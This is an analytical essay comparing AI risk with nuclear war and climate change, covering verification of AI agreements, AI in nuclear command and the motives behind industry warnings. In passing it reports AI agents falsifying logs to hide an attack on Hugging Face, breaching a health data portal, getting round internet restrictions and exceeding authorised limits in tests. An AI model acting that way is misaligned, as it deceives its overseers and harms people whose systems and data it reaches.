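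The table shows why evidence alone hasn't settled this. Its loss-of-control route has three steps that nobody has observed. Giving each step a 50% chance, assuming the previous one has happened, produces a 12.5% chance of extinction, which is close to Ord's estimate for AI. If each step has a 10% chance instead, the result is 0.1%, which matches his estimate for nuclear war. Nothing that happened in 2026 comes close to showing which probabilities are right.

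Each side also has trouble applying its standard consistently. Kemp and colleagues argue that large uncertainties about dangerous surprises are a reason to "prioritize rather than neglect them", and people who fear superintelligence say much the same about AI. Someone who accepts that argument for climate change needs a reason to reject it for AI. The best reason is that climate scientists can extrapolate from measurements of the planet, while nobody has a superintelligence to study. But someone who ranks AI first because of an unproven worst case can't consistently dismiss climate change because its worst case is also unproven.

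## Whether AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons or carbon emissions

Most arguments for ranking AI first rely on Coxon and Hinton's claim that people know how to control nuclear weapons and carbon emissions, but not AI. "Control" can mean using laws, treaties and inspections to get a technology's owners to limit what they do with it, or it can mean getting the technology itself to do what its owners want. Warheads and coal-fired power stations have no aims of their own, so controlling them almost entirely means controlling people, while AI may need both kinds of control.

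The researcher Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* and listed what each brings to policymakers' attention. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons makes them think about races between states and the spread of the technology, while comparing it to a pollutant makes them think about its energy use or its effect on the quality of information. Maas describes analogies as more or less suitable for a purpose rather than wrong. But he warns that an analogy can miss a key trait of a technology or suggest one it lacks, which is a good reason to test the nuclear comparison one feature at a time.

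### Uranium, chips and software

A released AI model is harder to contain than a nuclear weapon. A bomb needs scarce materials, while a trained model is only a file, which nobody can recall after its release. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that models spread cheaply once someone releases their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

Stolen AI models are also easier to use than stolen nuclear secrets. Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still had to build its own plants and did not test a bomb until 1949. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only computers to run it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports Ord's view that key ideas about AI would leak even from a project as well guarded as Los Alamos.

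Training a new model is easier to control because it takes large numbers of advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). TSMC depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The supply of these chips is therefore more concentrated than the supply of uranium for nuclear weapons, which is mined in many countries.

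Control over AI through chip exports may not last. The AI Frontiers commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* cites reports of large-scale chip smuggling into China and predicts that Chinese companies will eventually catch up. Better algorithms also let developers do more with fewer chips. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. But he also said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may legally buy, because it is building its own supply (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Export controls delay a rival, but they also give it a reason to develop its own chips.

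Another weakness of controlling AI through chips is that, unlike uranium, chips can be used over the internet. A company can rent computing power in another country without owning a chip, and the United States moved to restrict such remote access for Chinese companies that same month.

### Companies instead of states

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, while AI development spans "tens of firms and countries", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Any limit on AI would therefore need more parties to agree, which makes AI harder to control.

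But private ownership also makes AI easier to control in one way, because a government can search a company's offices, fine it or shut it down, and nobody can do that to a state with nuclear weapons. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, despite sanctions and years of diplomacy. American and Chinese regulators have far more power over their own AI companies than the world has over North Korea. However, neither government wants to restrain its companies unless the other does too, which is much the same problem as in nuclear arms control.

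### A weapon that waits for orders

A warhead does nothing until someone uses it, so engineers fit warheads with coded locks, called permissive action links, to stop a thief or a rogue officer from setting them off. An AI agent is useful because it acts without waiting for an order at every step, so such a lock would defeat much of its purpose.

AI agents may also interfere with the means of checking on them, which nuclear warheads cannot do. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the OpenAI agents in the July attack on Hugging Face tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. It adds that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. This risk of interference is the best reason to think AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons, because it would remain even if every government cooperated.

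But people have not controlled nuclear weapons as well as Coxon's remark suggests. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine, whose crew could not tell whether war had begun. By most accounts, the captain considered firing a nuclear torpedo and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1979 a training exercise on an American warning computer looked like a massive Soviet attack until officers checked it against other sensors. In 1983 sunlight on clouds triggered a Soviet satellite warning of American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, though he was not certain.

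In all these cases, the weapons would be used only if someone gave the order, but bad information could have led someone to give it. Some of the credit that Gates gave the non-proliferation system belongs to luck and to a few officers who doubted what they saw. These incidents narrow the gap between nuclear weapons and AI only by showing that nuclear weapons are less well controlled than people assume.

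### Deterrence and civilian benefits

Countries with nuclear weapons have refrained from using them partly because they expect retaliation. Deterrence requires an identifiable opponent with something to lose. A small group that spreads an engineered disease may not meet either condition, and nobody knows whether threats would work on a superintelligence.

Threats might still work between governments. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which countries would deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the data centres involved. Data centres are large and vulnerable, so the threat is believable. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* describes the nuclear analogy as provocative but useful for underlining the potential for catastrophe.

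The proposal's main weakness is timing. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a country approaches superintelligence gradually and mostly out of sight, so its rivals would have to guess when to strike. Striking too late would fail, and striking too early might start a war with a nuclear power over an ordinary research project. AI Frontiers also argues that even an old, crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees as it improves, so there is no obvious line to defend.

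Nuclear arms control also depended partly on both superpowers accepting that neither could win a nuclear war. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, doubts that AI offers the same basis for restraint, because the winner of a race might gain a lasting monopoly. But if leaders became convinced that nobody could control a superintelligence, they would expect the winner to be in as much danger as everyone else, and would have a strong shared interest in stopping. They don't appear to believe that yet. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Anews, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). The next day, Bessent described AI as a competition in which American companies needed to keep their lead.

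AI is harder to control than nuclear technology because limiting it means giving up more civilian benefits. Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and many countries do without it, while AI has uses in almost every industry. AI Frontiers concludes that governments should regulate AI through bodies like those that set standards for aviation and telecommunications, instead of pursuing an equivalent of the IAEA.

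Some critics overstate how clear the line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology was. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where peaceful use ended, and that governments had to negotiate the line. Even so, an inspector at an enrichment plant can measure how enriched the uranium is, and levels far above what a power station needs are a clear warning. By contrast, the chips used to train a model to discover drugs can also be used to train one to design diseases, and they look the same in both cases.

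AI Frontiers argues convincingly that nuclear rules would suit ordinary AI badly, but it is less convincing about superintelligence, which it mentions only as an ambiguous and unproven concept. Most of the leaders who make the comparison are afraid of superintelligence. Hatz adds that the analogy can be useful even where it does not hold, because it shows what to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei's proposal to deny China advanced chips while seeking its cooperation could fail for the same reason.

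### Checking whether a rival has kept its word

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Uppsala University, 2026). Inspectors would have to check how an AI model was made, because a finished model can be sent over a network, whereas a missile is a large object that has to leave by the gate. A large training run is fairly visible because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity and cooling.

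Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged which AI agreements that countries might make could be verified. The table gives most of their findings.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious work? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
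| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The agreements that matter most to people who fear loss of control are those that regulate data centres, which nobody can verify today. Harack and colleagues propose a method that would also protect each country's secrets:

1. Equipment in a data centre turns the code and data of each computation into a short string of characters. The string reveals nothing about the data, but nobody can change the data later without the two ceasing to match.
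2. The data centre's owner sends the real code and data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that the countries have built and inspected together.
3. Software there confirms that the data match the string and tests whether the computation broke the agreed rules.
4. The other country receives only the result.

The recording equipment could go into the network around the AI chips, so nobody would have to redesign the chips. Engineers might build it in as little as several months, but installing it everywhere would take much longer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) describes simpler checks, such as repeating a sample of a data centre's work on trusted hardware or inferring what the chips are doing from their power use.

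Harack and colleagues concluded that verification is feasible even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers could spread one training run across many small data centres. This makes their technical case fairly robust, but they say verification depends on political will. AI is harder to inspect now than missiles were, though that might change in a few years.

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks better technology could make agreement harder. He starts with the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and scientists could not settle how much doubt was acceptable. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

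Daley expects the same argument over AI, and also expects that software for finding a hidden training run in a rival's records can be used to work out how fast the rival could mobilise its computers for war. A country that fears this will hand over less data, so its rival will be less sure that it is complying and will demand more. He therefore considers a more modest deal, in which each side announces its large training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them, without any cap on what they build.

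Verification is also limited because inspectors would measure computing power, not danger itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses computing power as a stand-in for risk because AI safety is not yet understood well enough to support a better rule. An inspector who finds weapons-grade uranium knows what it can do, but confirming the size of a training run doesn't show whether the resulting model is safe. Some models also gain abilities by working longer on each answer, with no new training run to detect.

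### A known remedy that governments have not carried out

Hinton said it was easy to recommend what to do about climate change. Governments agreed in a 1992 UN treaty to prevent dangerous warming, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. Most of the benefit of burning a tonne of coal goes to whoever burns it, while the harm is spread across the world and over centuries. Each country therefore gains by leaving the cuts to others.

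Superintelligence also has a known remedy, which is not to build it. Hinton dismissed even a six-month pause as unrealistic, but rapid cuts in emissions have proved unrealistic too, so his contrast with climate change is weaker than it sounds. In both cases, the difficulty is getting everyone to cooperate. The difference is that fossil fuels have substitutes, such as solar power, which has become about 90% cheaper since 2010, while nobody has a proven way to get the benefits of superintelligence without the danger.

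In some respects, AI should be easier to restrain than carbon emissions. Only a handful of companies can train the most advanced models, while billions of people burn fossil fuels, directly or indirectly. Giving up coal and oil without replacing them would leave people cold and hungry, but nobody yet depends on a superintelligence.

Partial success helps much more with climate change, though. If half the world's countries cut their emissions, the planet warms less, but a single company could still cause a catastrophe by building an uncontrollable superintelligence, even if every other company refused to. Climate scientists can also measure the carbon dioxide in the air and warn governments decades ahead, which gives governments time to correct a policy that isn't working. If AI improves as fast as Amodei expects, they may not have time for a second attempt at controlling it.

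The record on climate change therefore gives little support for ranking AI as the lower risk, because people who want to control AI face similar conflicts of interest and also lack an agreed technical solution.

### AI in nuclear command

The Federation of American Scientists' objection to ranking AI separately is strongest for nuclear war, because AI could make it more likely. Armed forces can use AI to analyse intelligence, watch for incoming missiles and suggest how to respond. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, published by War on the Rocks, reports that researchers have found some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, more inclined to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. The article also says that the United States and China almost went to war in the spring of 2026 because of a false intelligence report produced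 by AI.

The US and Chinese governments both say that people must make the final decision. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Two years later, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had extended the principle to all major military action. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this did not appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

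The principle is worth having, but it covers only the last step. Petrov had the authority to call the warning false, and he had reason to doubt it because he thought a real attack would involve far more than a few missiles. An officer with minutes to decide and a confident AI summary of hundreds of sources may have no similar reason for doubt. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they can't use the term for very different amounts of automation. He also proposes banning AI systems from attacking nuclear command networks on their own, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

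These connections make it impossible to divide the total risk neatly between AI and nuclear weapons, but the two can still be ranked for some purposes. Suppose the chance of nuclear war this century is 10% without AI and 15% with it. Removing nuclear weapons would eliminate the whole 15%, while removing AI would eliminate 5%, plus the risk of any catastrophes AI might cause without nuclear weapons. The 5% is counted in both figures, so they add up to more than the total risk, but a government could still compare them when deciding which to address first.

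Identifying where the risks overlap is often more useful than ranking them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. A new treaty that gave leaders more time to decide how to respond to a warning would reduce the danger from false warnings produced by AI, as well as from those produced by faulty satellites and computers, as in the past.

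### AI's electricity use and its promised climate benefits

AI also affects the climate through the electricity it uses. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected that their consumption would more than double by 2030, to just under 3% of the world total. The figures cover all data centres, not only those that run AI, but AI is the main reason for the growth. How much carbon this adds depends on whether the power comes from gas and coal or from low-carbon sources.

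Company leaders say that AI will more than make up for this. Altman listed "fixing the climate" among AI's eventual triumphs in his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*. That year Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said the world would miss its climate goals anyway, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back.

The International Energy Agency calculated that wide adoption of existing AI applications, such as running power grids and factories more efficiently, could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035. That is several times what it expects data centres to emit. But it warned that nothing currently guarantees such adoption, and the savings would be far smaller than the cuts needed to stop global warming. AI can also help companies find and extract more oil and gas.

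A deeper problem with Schmidt's bet is that clean power is already cheap, and the main obstacles now are political and practical, such as building power lines and closing coal plants that still make money. AI might design a better battery, but it can't make governments agree to use it. If a future superintelligence could remove those obstacles, the benefit would depend on people being able to control it.

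On current figures, AI's effect on the climate is modest, whether helpful or harmful. That effect is a poor reason to rank AI above or below climate change as a risk. AI is also much less closely connected to climate change than to nuclear war.

### What evidence would settle the question

A realistic trial would reveal more about verification than further argument would. One team could try to hide a large training run in a working data centre while another tried to detect it, and independent judges could record how often the inspectors succeeded, how quickly, and what secrets they learned. Daley recommends joint tests like this before governments fix their negotiating positions. As a precedent, a group of scientists spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and their work later went into the 1996 test-ban treaty. If inspectors could reliably catch a forbidden run before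 it finished, without learning much else, then controlling AI developers would be about as hard as controlling nuclear states. If determined cheats kept evading detection, Coxon's contrast would look much stronger.

To test alignment methods, researchers can train a model to pursue a hidden goal and ask a separate team to find it. Success would mean more if the team could also predict the model's behavior in new situations, and if the same methods kept working on each more capable generation. Methods that work on today's models but fail on the next ones would be a warning, even before any accident.

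Neither kind of control would make up for a lack of the other. With perfect inspection, the United States could be sure that China had kept its promises, but neither country would learn whether its own AI would obey. A perfectly obedient AI would still obey someone who asked it to design a plague.

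## Whether the speakers' interests count against the warnings

Outsiders can't see most of what happens inside an AI company, so they have to decide how far to trust the people who run it. Those people have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the largest such share sale in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

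Critics accuse leaders who say that AI could end humanity of advertising their products, seeking rules that shut out smaller rivals, trying to escape lawsuits, and drawing attention away from harm that AI has already done. A company could be doing any one of these without doing the others.

### Warnings as advertising

Comparing a product with a nuclear weapon also implies that it is extremely powerful, which investors like to hear. After the attack on Hugging Face, AI companies talked about rogue agents both to market themselves and to press for regulation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a $30 trillion market.

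The charge of self-interest is hard to apply to the earliest warnings, because Musk had no AI company in August 2014 and Altman had none when he wrote his blog post in February 2015. But both helped found OpenAI that December, and fear of careless AI could have attracted money and staff to a project that promised to be careful. Altman said in June 2015 that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but there would be "great companies" in the meantime.

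Alarm about a product can also hurt its maker. In spring 2026, banks and officials became worried about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial system. Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that by June the US Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Mythos and its consumer version, Fable, and Anthropic was negotiating to bring them back online. Anthropic may not have foreseen this, so the episode doesn't prove that its warnings were sincere, but it suggests that frightening people is a risky way to sell software.

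Advertising can also contain true claims. Afifi-Sabet reports in *Quote of the day by legendary computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton* that critics see the companies' announcements of AI break-ins as marketing that presents human mistakes as proof of powerful technology. Even if the critics are right about the purpose, the attack on Hugging Face had a victim outside OpenAI, so nobody has to take OpenAI's word that it happened.

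### Rules that protect the leaders

Regulatory capture happens when companies get rules that serve themselves instead of the public. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a congressional committee in September that capture by the large AI companies "will stop innovation", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. A safety law can have this effect even if its supporters mean well, because a rich company can afford audits that a start-up can't.

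The rules that Amodei proposed in June would apply only to developers with very large revenues or research budgets. Lawfare, a site about law and security, notes that he has repeatedly argued for sparing smaller companies that are not working on the most advanced AI. This is a good answer to concerns about start-ups, but a weaker one for a challenger that has just become big enough to be covered, because it would face the same audits as Anthropic with less money to pay for them.

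A limit on the speed of progress could protect whichever company is ahead when it begins. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, over an alleged illegal pact to slow down, which they argue makes their subscriptions less valuable. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, still considers the danger real. He said that AI "could kill us all" if its safety depends on private, self-serving agreements between these companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

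China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, made a similar complaint on behalf of foreign rivals. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the newspaper called the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". The complaint has some merit, because Amodei openly wants to keep China behind.

But AI companies have often fought regulation. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety requirements. It would be odd for companies that hoped to profit from such rules to oppose them. Amodei now wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, whereas a company seeking regulatory capture would more naturally ask for one weak national law that overrides the states.

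### Protection from lawsuits

Huang made the charge about liability in September 2026, when he told CBS News to "read between the lines" of the calls for a slowdown. "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have," he said, according to Financial Express. Bessent agreed, saying a liability shield would be "good business for them, bad business for the American people" (Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*).

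Whether they are right depends on which laws the companies want relief from. Antitrust law stops rivals from agreeing to compete less, while liability law makes a company pay for harm it causes. In his September essay, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law that would let companies discuss safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast* notes that Bessent has not named the companies he says asked for liability shields.

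In April, however, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield developers of the most advanced AI from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for over $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply even if the AI had helped someone make a nuclear or biological weapon. An OpenAI spokesperson told PPC Land that the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

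Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". In November, Amodei wrote that new regulation should not weaken existing liability or protect companies that obey it from being sued (quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Huang's charge is therefore a fair description of OpenAI's position in Illinois, but not of Amodei's.

OpenAI's support for the bill is a reason to doubt how carefully it would behave, but not to doubt its warnings. A company that really expected its product to cause mass deaths would have more reason to want legal protection than one that was only pretending to.

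Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because he sells AI should also discount Huang's reassurance, because Huang has a commercial interest too. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips that companies use to train AI, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales. Huang wants AI developed "as fast as we can" (CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026)).

### Harms already done

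Gebru and the *Nature* editorial mostly criticized the effects of the warnings. Talk of extinction could distract people from biased or exploitative AI even if every speaker was sincere.

The charge that the warnings are meant to distract from present harms doesn't quite fit Amodei. With his June proposals, Anthropic also suggested wage insurance and a bigger safety net for people whose work AI disrupts, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But those measures would do nothing for the data workers, writers and artists whom Gebru and Bender accuse companies of exploiting. Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, raised a subtler concern, that definitive statements about AI can end up as "a way to escape collective responsibility", presumably because nobody has to answer for a disaster that seems inevitable.

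### Reasons to keep quiet

Gates says the industry has an interest in keeping quiet about the risk. In August 2026 he said that people who understand AI are "very worried" in private but tell one another not to say so, because it is bad for "the next trillion dollars we’re trying to raise". He named nobody, so this is hearsay that outsiders can't check. He admitted to the New York Times that his wealth and his record at Microsoft might make him a flawed messenger. But he has not run a technology company for years, and his account fits what executives were saying in public before 2025.

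In December 2024 a journalist writing a book about the race to superintelligence tested the charge that the warnings were marketing by collecting tech leaders' statements about extinction. He or she found that Musk was the only sitting head of a Big Tech firm who had said outright that AI threatened human extinction, though the others should have been eager to say so too if such talk helped their companies. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called them "overhyped", and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Zuckerberg, who did not want lawmakers to think that companies like his would do harm, had invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings.

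This is good evidence against a conspiracy of the whole industry, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, which were much smaller then and had more need to attract attention. One reader of the journalist's essay objected that Altman might have used fear to win support for OpenAI and stopped once it became inconvenient. Altman did sound more cheerful as the company grew, and said in November 2023 that he didn't think everyone would go extinct. The journalist thought that Altman had probably believed his warnings in 2015, and that pressure from investors and regulators had quietened him since.

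In September 2026 Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed Amodei's call to slow down, while Huang rejected it and Amazon declined to support it. The companies that train the most advanced models now tend to give the warnings, and some of the companies that sell them chips and computing power tend to resist. The developers may know more, because they see new models first. But a slowdown would also hurt suppliers more than it would hurt a developer already in the lead, so either knowledge or self-interest could explain the split.

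Gates's explanation for the silence also looks weaker than it did in August. Amodei published his warning in September, and Anthropic raised a record sum two months later. His warning evidently didn't deter investors, though that doesn't mean it attracted them.

People who leave their companies before speaking avoid much of this suspicion. Hinton left Google in 2023 and Coxon left Anthropic in 2026, so neither was promoting an employer's next product. They could still be mistaken or enjoy the attention.

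### What the companies have done

Musk's conduct is the hardest to reconcile with his words. After years of warnings, he signed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, then launched xAI that July. When he endorsed Amodei's plan in 2026, he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which involved models that OpenAI had not released. Musk has committed himself to very little, though he may believe that others will build superintelligence anyway and that he would do it better.

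Anthropic's record is mixed. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. With such a lead, it would give up much less by pausing than it might have under the original pledge. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but the public now has to rely on his word instead of a written commitment.

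In the same essay, Amodei announced a sacrifice by Anthropic. The company postponed the main training of its next flagship model from November to January, and he said that no safety incident had forced it to. It moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others were due to follow. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using its most advanced new models to help build later ones, and that delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

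Six weeks is a short delay, and smaller research projects continued during it. Amodei announced the delay 11 days after the company's shares began trading, so he can't have meant the announcement to help sell them. But announcing it before the sale would have been a bigger gamble and better evidence of sincerity.

OpenAI gave up more, although it had less choice. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training. In September it stopped training its most capable models to use tools until it had better safeguards, after an agent got round its internet restrictions. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the company then shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. These decisions suggest that OpenAI was worried about losing control of its agents.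 They are weaker evidence that its leaders fear extinction, because a company that feared only lawsuits and bad publicity might have done the same.

Huang thinks the companies' complaints about competition are an excuse. He told Ezra Klein that a company that believes its product is unsafe can choose not to launch it, and that if it has no way to contain its experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He is right that nobody forces a company to release a model. But a company that holds back alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead, which is the main reason people worried about AI give for building it at all.

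### The argument for being the careful one

Amodei makes the fullest version of that argument. He says several organisations can build powerful AI, so how they do it matters, and a responsible company can lead the others to follow its example in what he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies usually take more interest in the practice. He admits that a leading company has more influence but also speeds up the whole field.

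The blogger thezvi replies that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race to superintelligence as well as to improve their safety. If even the best company's precautions are inadequate, that example does more harm than good. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place, which undermines the case for trying to lead. The blogger adds that Amodei never explains how Anthropic would realise that it could no longer build AI safely.

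OpenAI quickly promised to match Anthropic's offer of access for outside evaluators, which is good evidence that companies copy each other's safety measures. But thezvi reports that neither company has given the evaluators quite the access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property.

Any developer can also claim to be more careful than its rivals. OpenAI's founders presented it as a safer alternative to Google, and some of its senior staff left to found Anthropic because they wanted to be more careful than OpenAI. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board, then founded xAI. Each new company may have sincerely meant to make AI safer, but each also added to the competition.

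### How much a motive matters

A speaker's motive for giving a warning can't make the warning false. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from people's fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. People can also profit from a belief they hold sincerely. The commentator saanyaojha, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, considers Amodei earnest while accepting that Anthropic benefits from his view of AI. A sincere leader can still be biased, though, because people find it easier to believe things that suit them.

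A speaker's motive can affect how much a warning should persuade someone who cannot check it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is extremely dangerous, and then hears an executive say that it is. The table uses invented figures to show how much she should change her estimate.

| Speaker | Chance of warning if AI is dangerous | Chance of warning if it is not | Listener's new estimate |
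|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain or lose | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Gains from warning either way | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| Loses by warning | 30% | 3% | 53% |

If a speaker's interests would lead him to give the warning whether or not AI was dangerous, the warning is not evidence either way. A listener who put the risk at 10% before hearing it should stay at 10% rather than lower her estimate.

Much of the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on trusting executives. Anyone can examine Bostrom's argument about badly chosen goals, or compare Ord's estimates with those of the superforecasters. Alberto takes Amodei at his word partly because he thinks people can find flaws in the plan without questioning the motive. Trust matters more for claims about what happens inside the companies, such as Amodei's statement that AI has been speeding up work on its own successors since the summer.

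The heads of AI companies may know things about AI that nobody else does, but that matters less when they compare AI with nuclear war or climate change, because they have no inside knowledge of nuclear arsenals or the climate. Even if they are completely honest, they are experts on only one of the risks they are ranking.

### How to tell alarm from marketing

Anthropic has said that it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its safeguards by January. If it does so while a competitor is about to overtake it, that would be strong evidence of sincerity, because the company gave up its formal pledge for fear of that situation. If it ends the delay in January with the safeguards unfinished, its critics will have a better case.

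Lobbying is another test, because a sincere company should support strict rules in private meetings as well as in essays, including rules that would cost it more than its rivals. Records of which bills each company tried to weaken would be better evidence than more speeches to the United Nations. Outside evaluators could also help if they could publish embarrassing findings without the company's permission.

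Researchers could also compare the dates of past warnings with the dates of product launches, share sales and safety incidents. Warnings meant as marketing should peak before launches and share sales. Sincere warnings should follow bad test results and accidents, and should ease when results are good, even when fear would be useful to the company.

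## How the comparison affects public opinion and policy

Most people learn about a leader's warning from a headline or a reporter's summary, not from the original. For several of the best-known comparisons, those headlines and summaries were stronger than what the leader had said or signed.

### How the press reworded the warnings

The Center for AI Safety's statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not compare the size of the risks. The center itself was the first to use stronger wording, in its "on Scale with Nuclear War" headline.

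Journalists changed the comparison further. Roose wrote in the New York Times that AI should count as a societal risk "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars". This is still advice about how to treat AI, but it equates the risks, whereas a government can have several priorities without ranking them equally. The Spokesman-Review's headline, *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023), omits "should", which turns the advice into a claim about how dangerous AI is.

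USA Today's *AI poses risk of extinction, tech leaders warn in open letter* went furthest, reporting that the signatories warned AI might carry "as high a risk of killing off humankind" as a nuclear war or a pandemic like COVID. This adds a claim about probability that signatories could have rejected for opposite reasons. Someone who shares Ord's estimates thinks an existential catastrophe from AI is a hundred times as likely as one from nuclear war and would find "as high" far too weak, while someone who thinks nuclear war is more likely to end humanity would find it too strong. The wording also implies that a disease like COVID might kill everyone, though COVID killed well under 1% of humanity.

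Reporters could have avoided this, as O'Brien did at the Associated Press. O'Brien wrote only that scientists and industry leaders had issued a new warning about the perils of AI, and then quoted the sentence. The other reporters quoted it too, so anyone who read carefully past the headline could have noticed the difference.

Hinton's comparison with climate change changed in similar ways within days. He told Reuters on 5 May 2023 that AI "might end up being more urgent". Coulter (2023), who interviewed him, wrote that AI "could pose" a more urgent threat, which is a fair summary. Three days later, Daniel introduced the same quotation in Fortune by writing that even the threat of climate change "doesn't compare to A.I." This removes the hedge and replaces urgency with a much broader claim, presumably about severity, which Hinton had deliberately avoided making.

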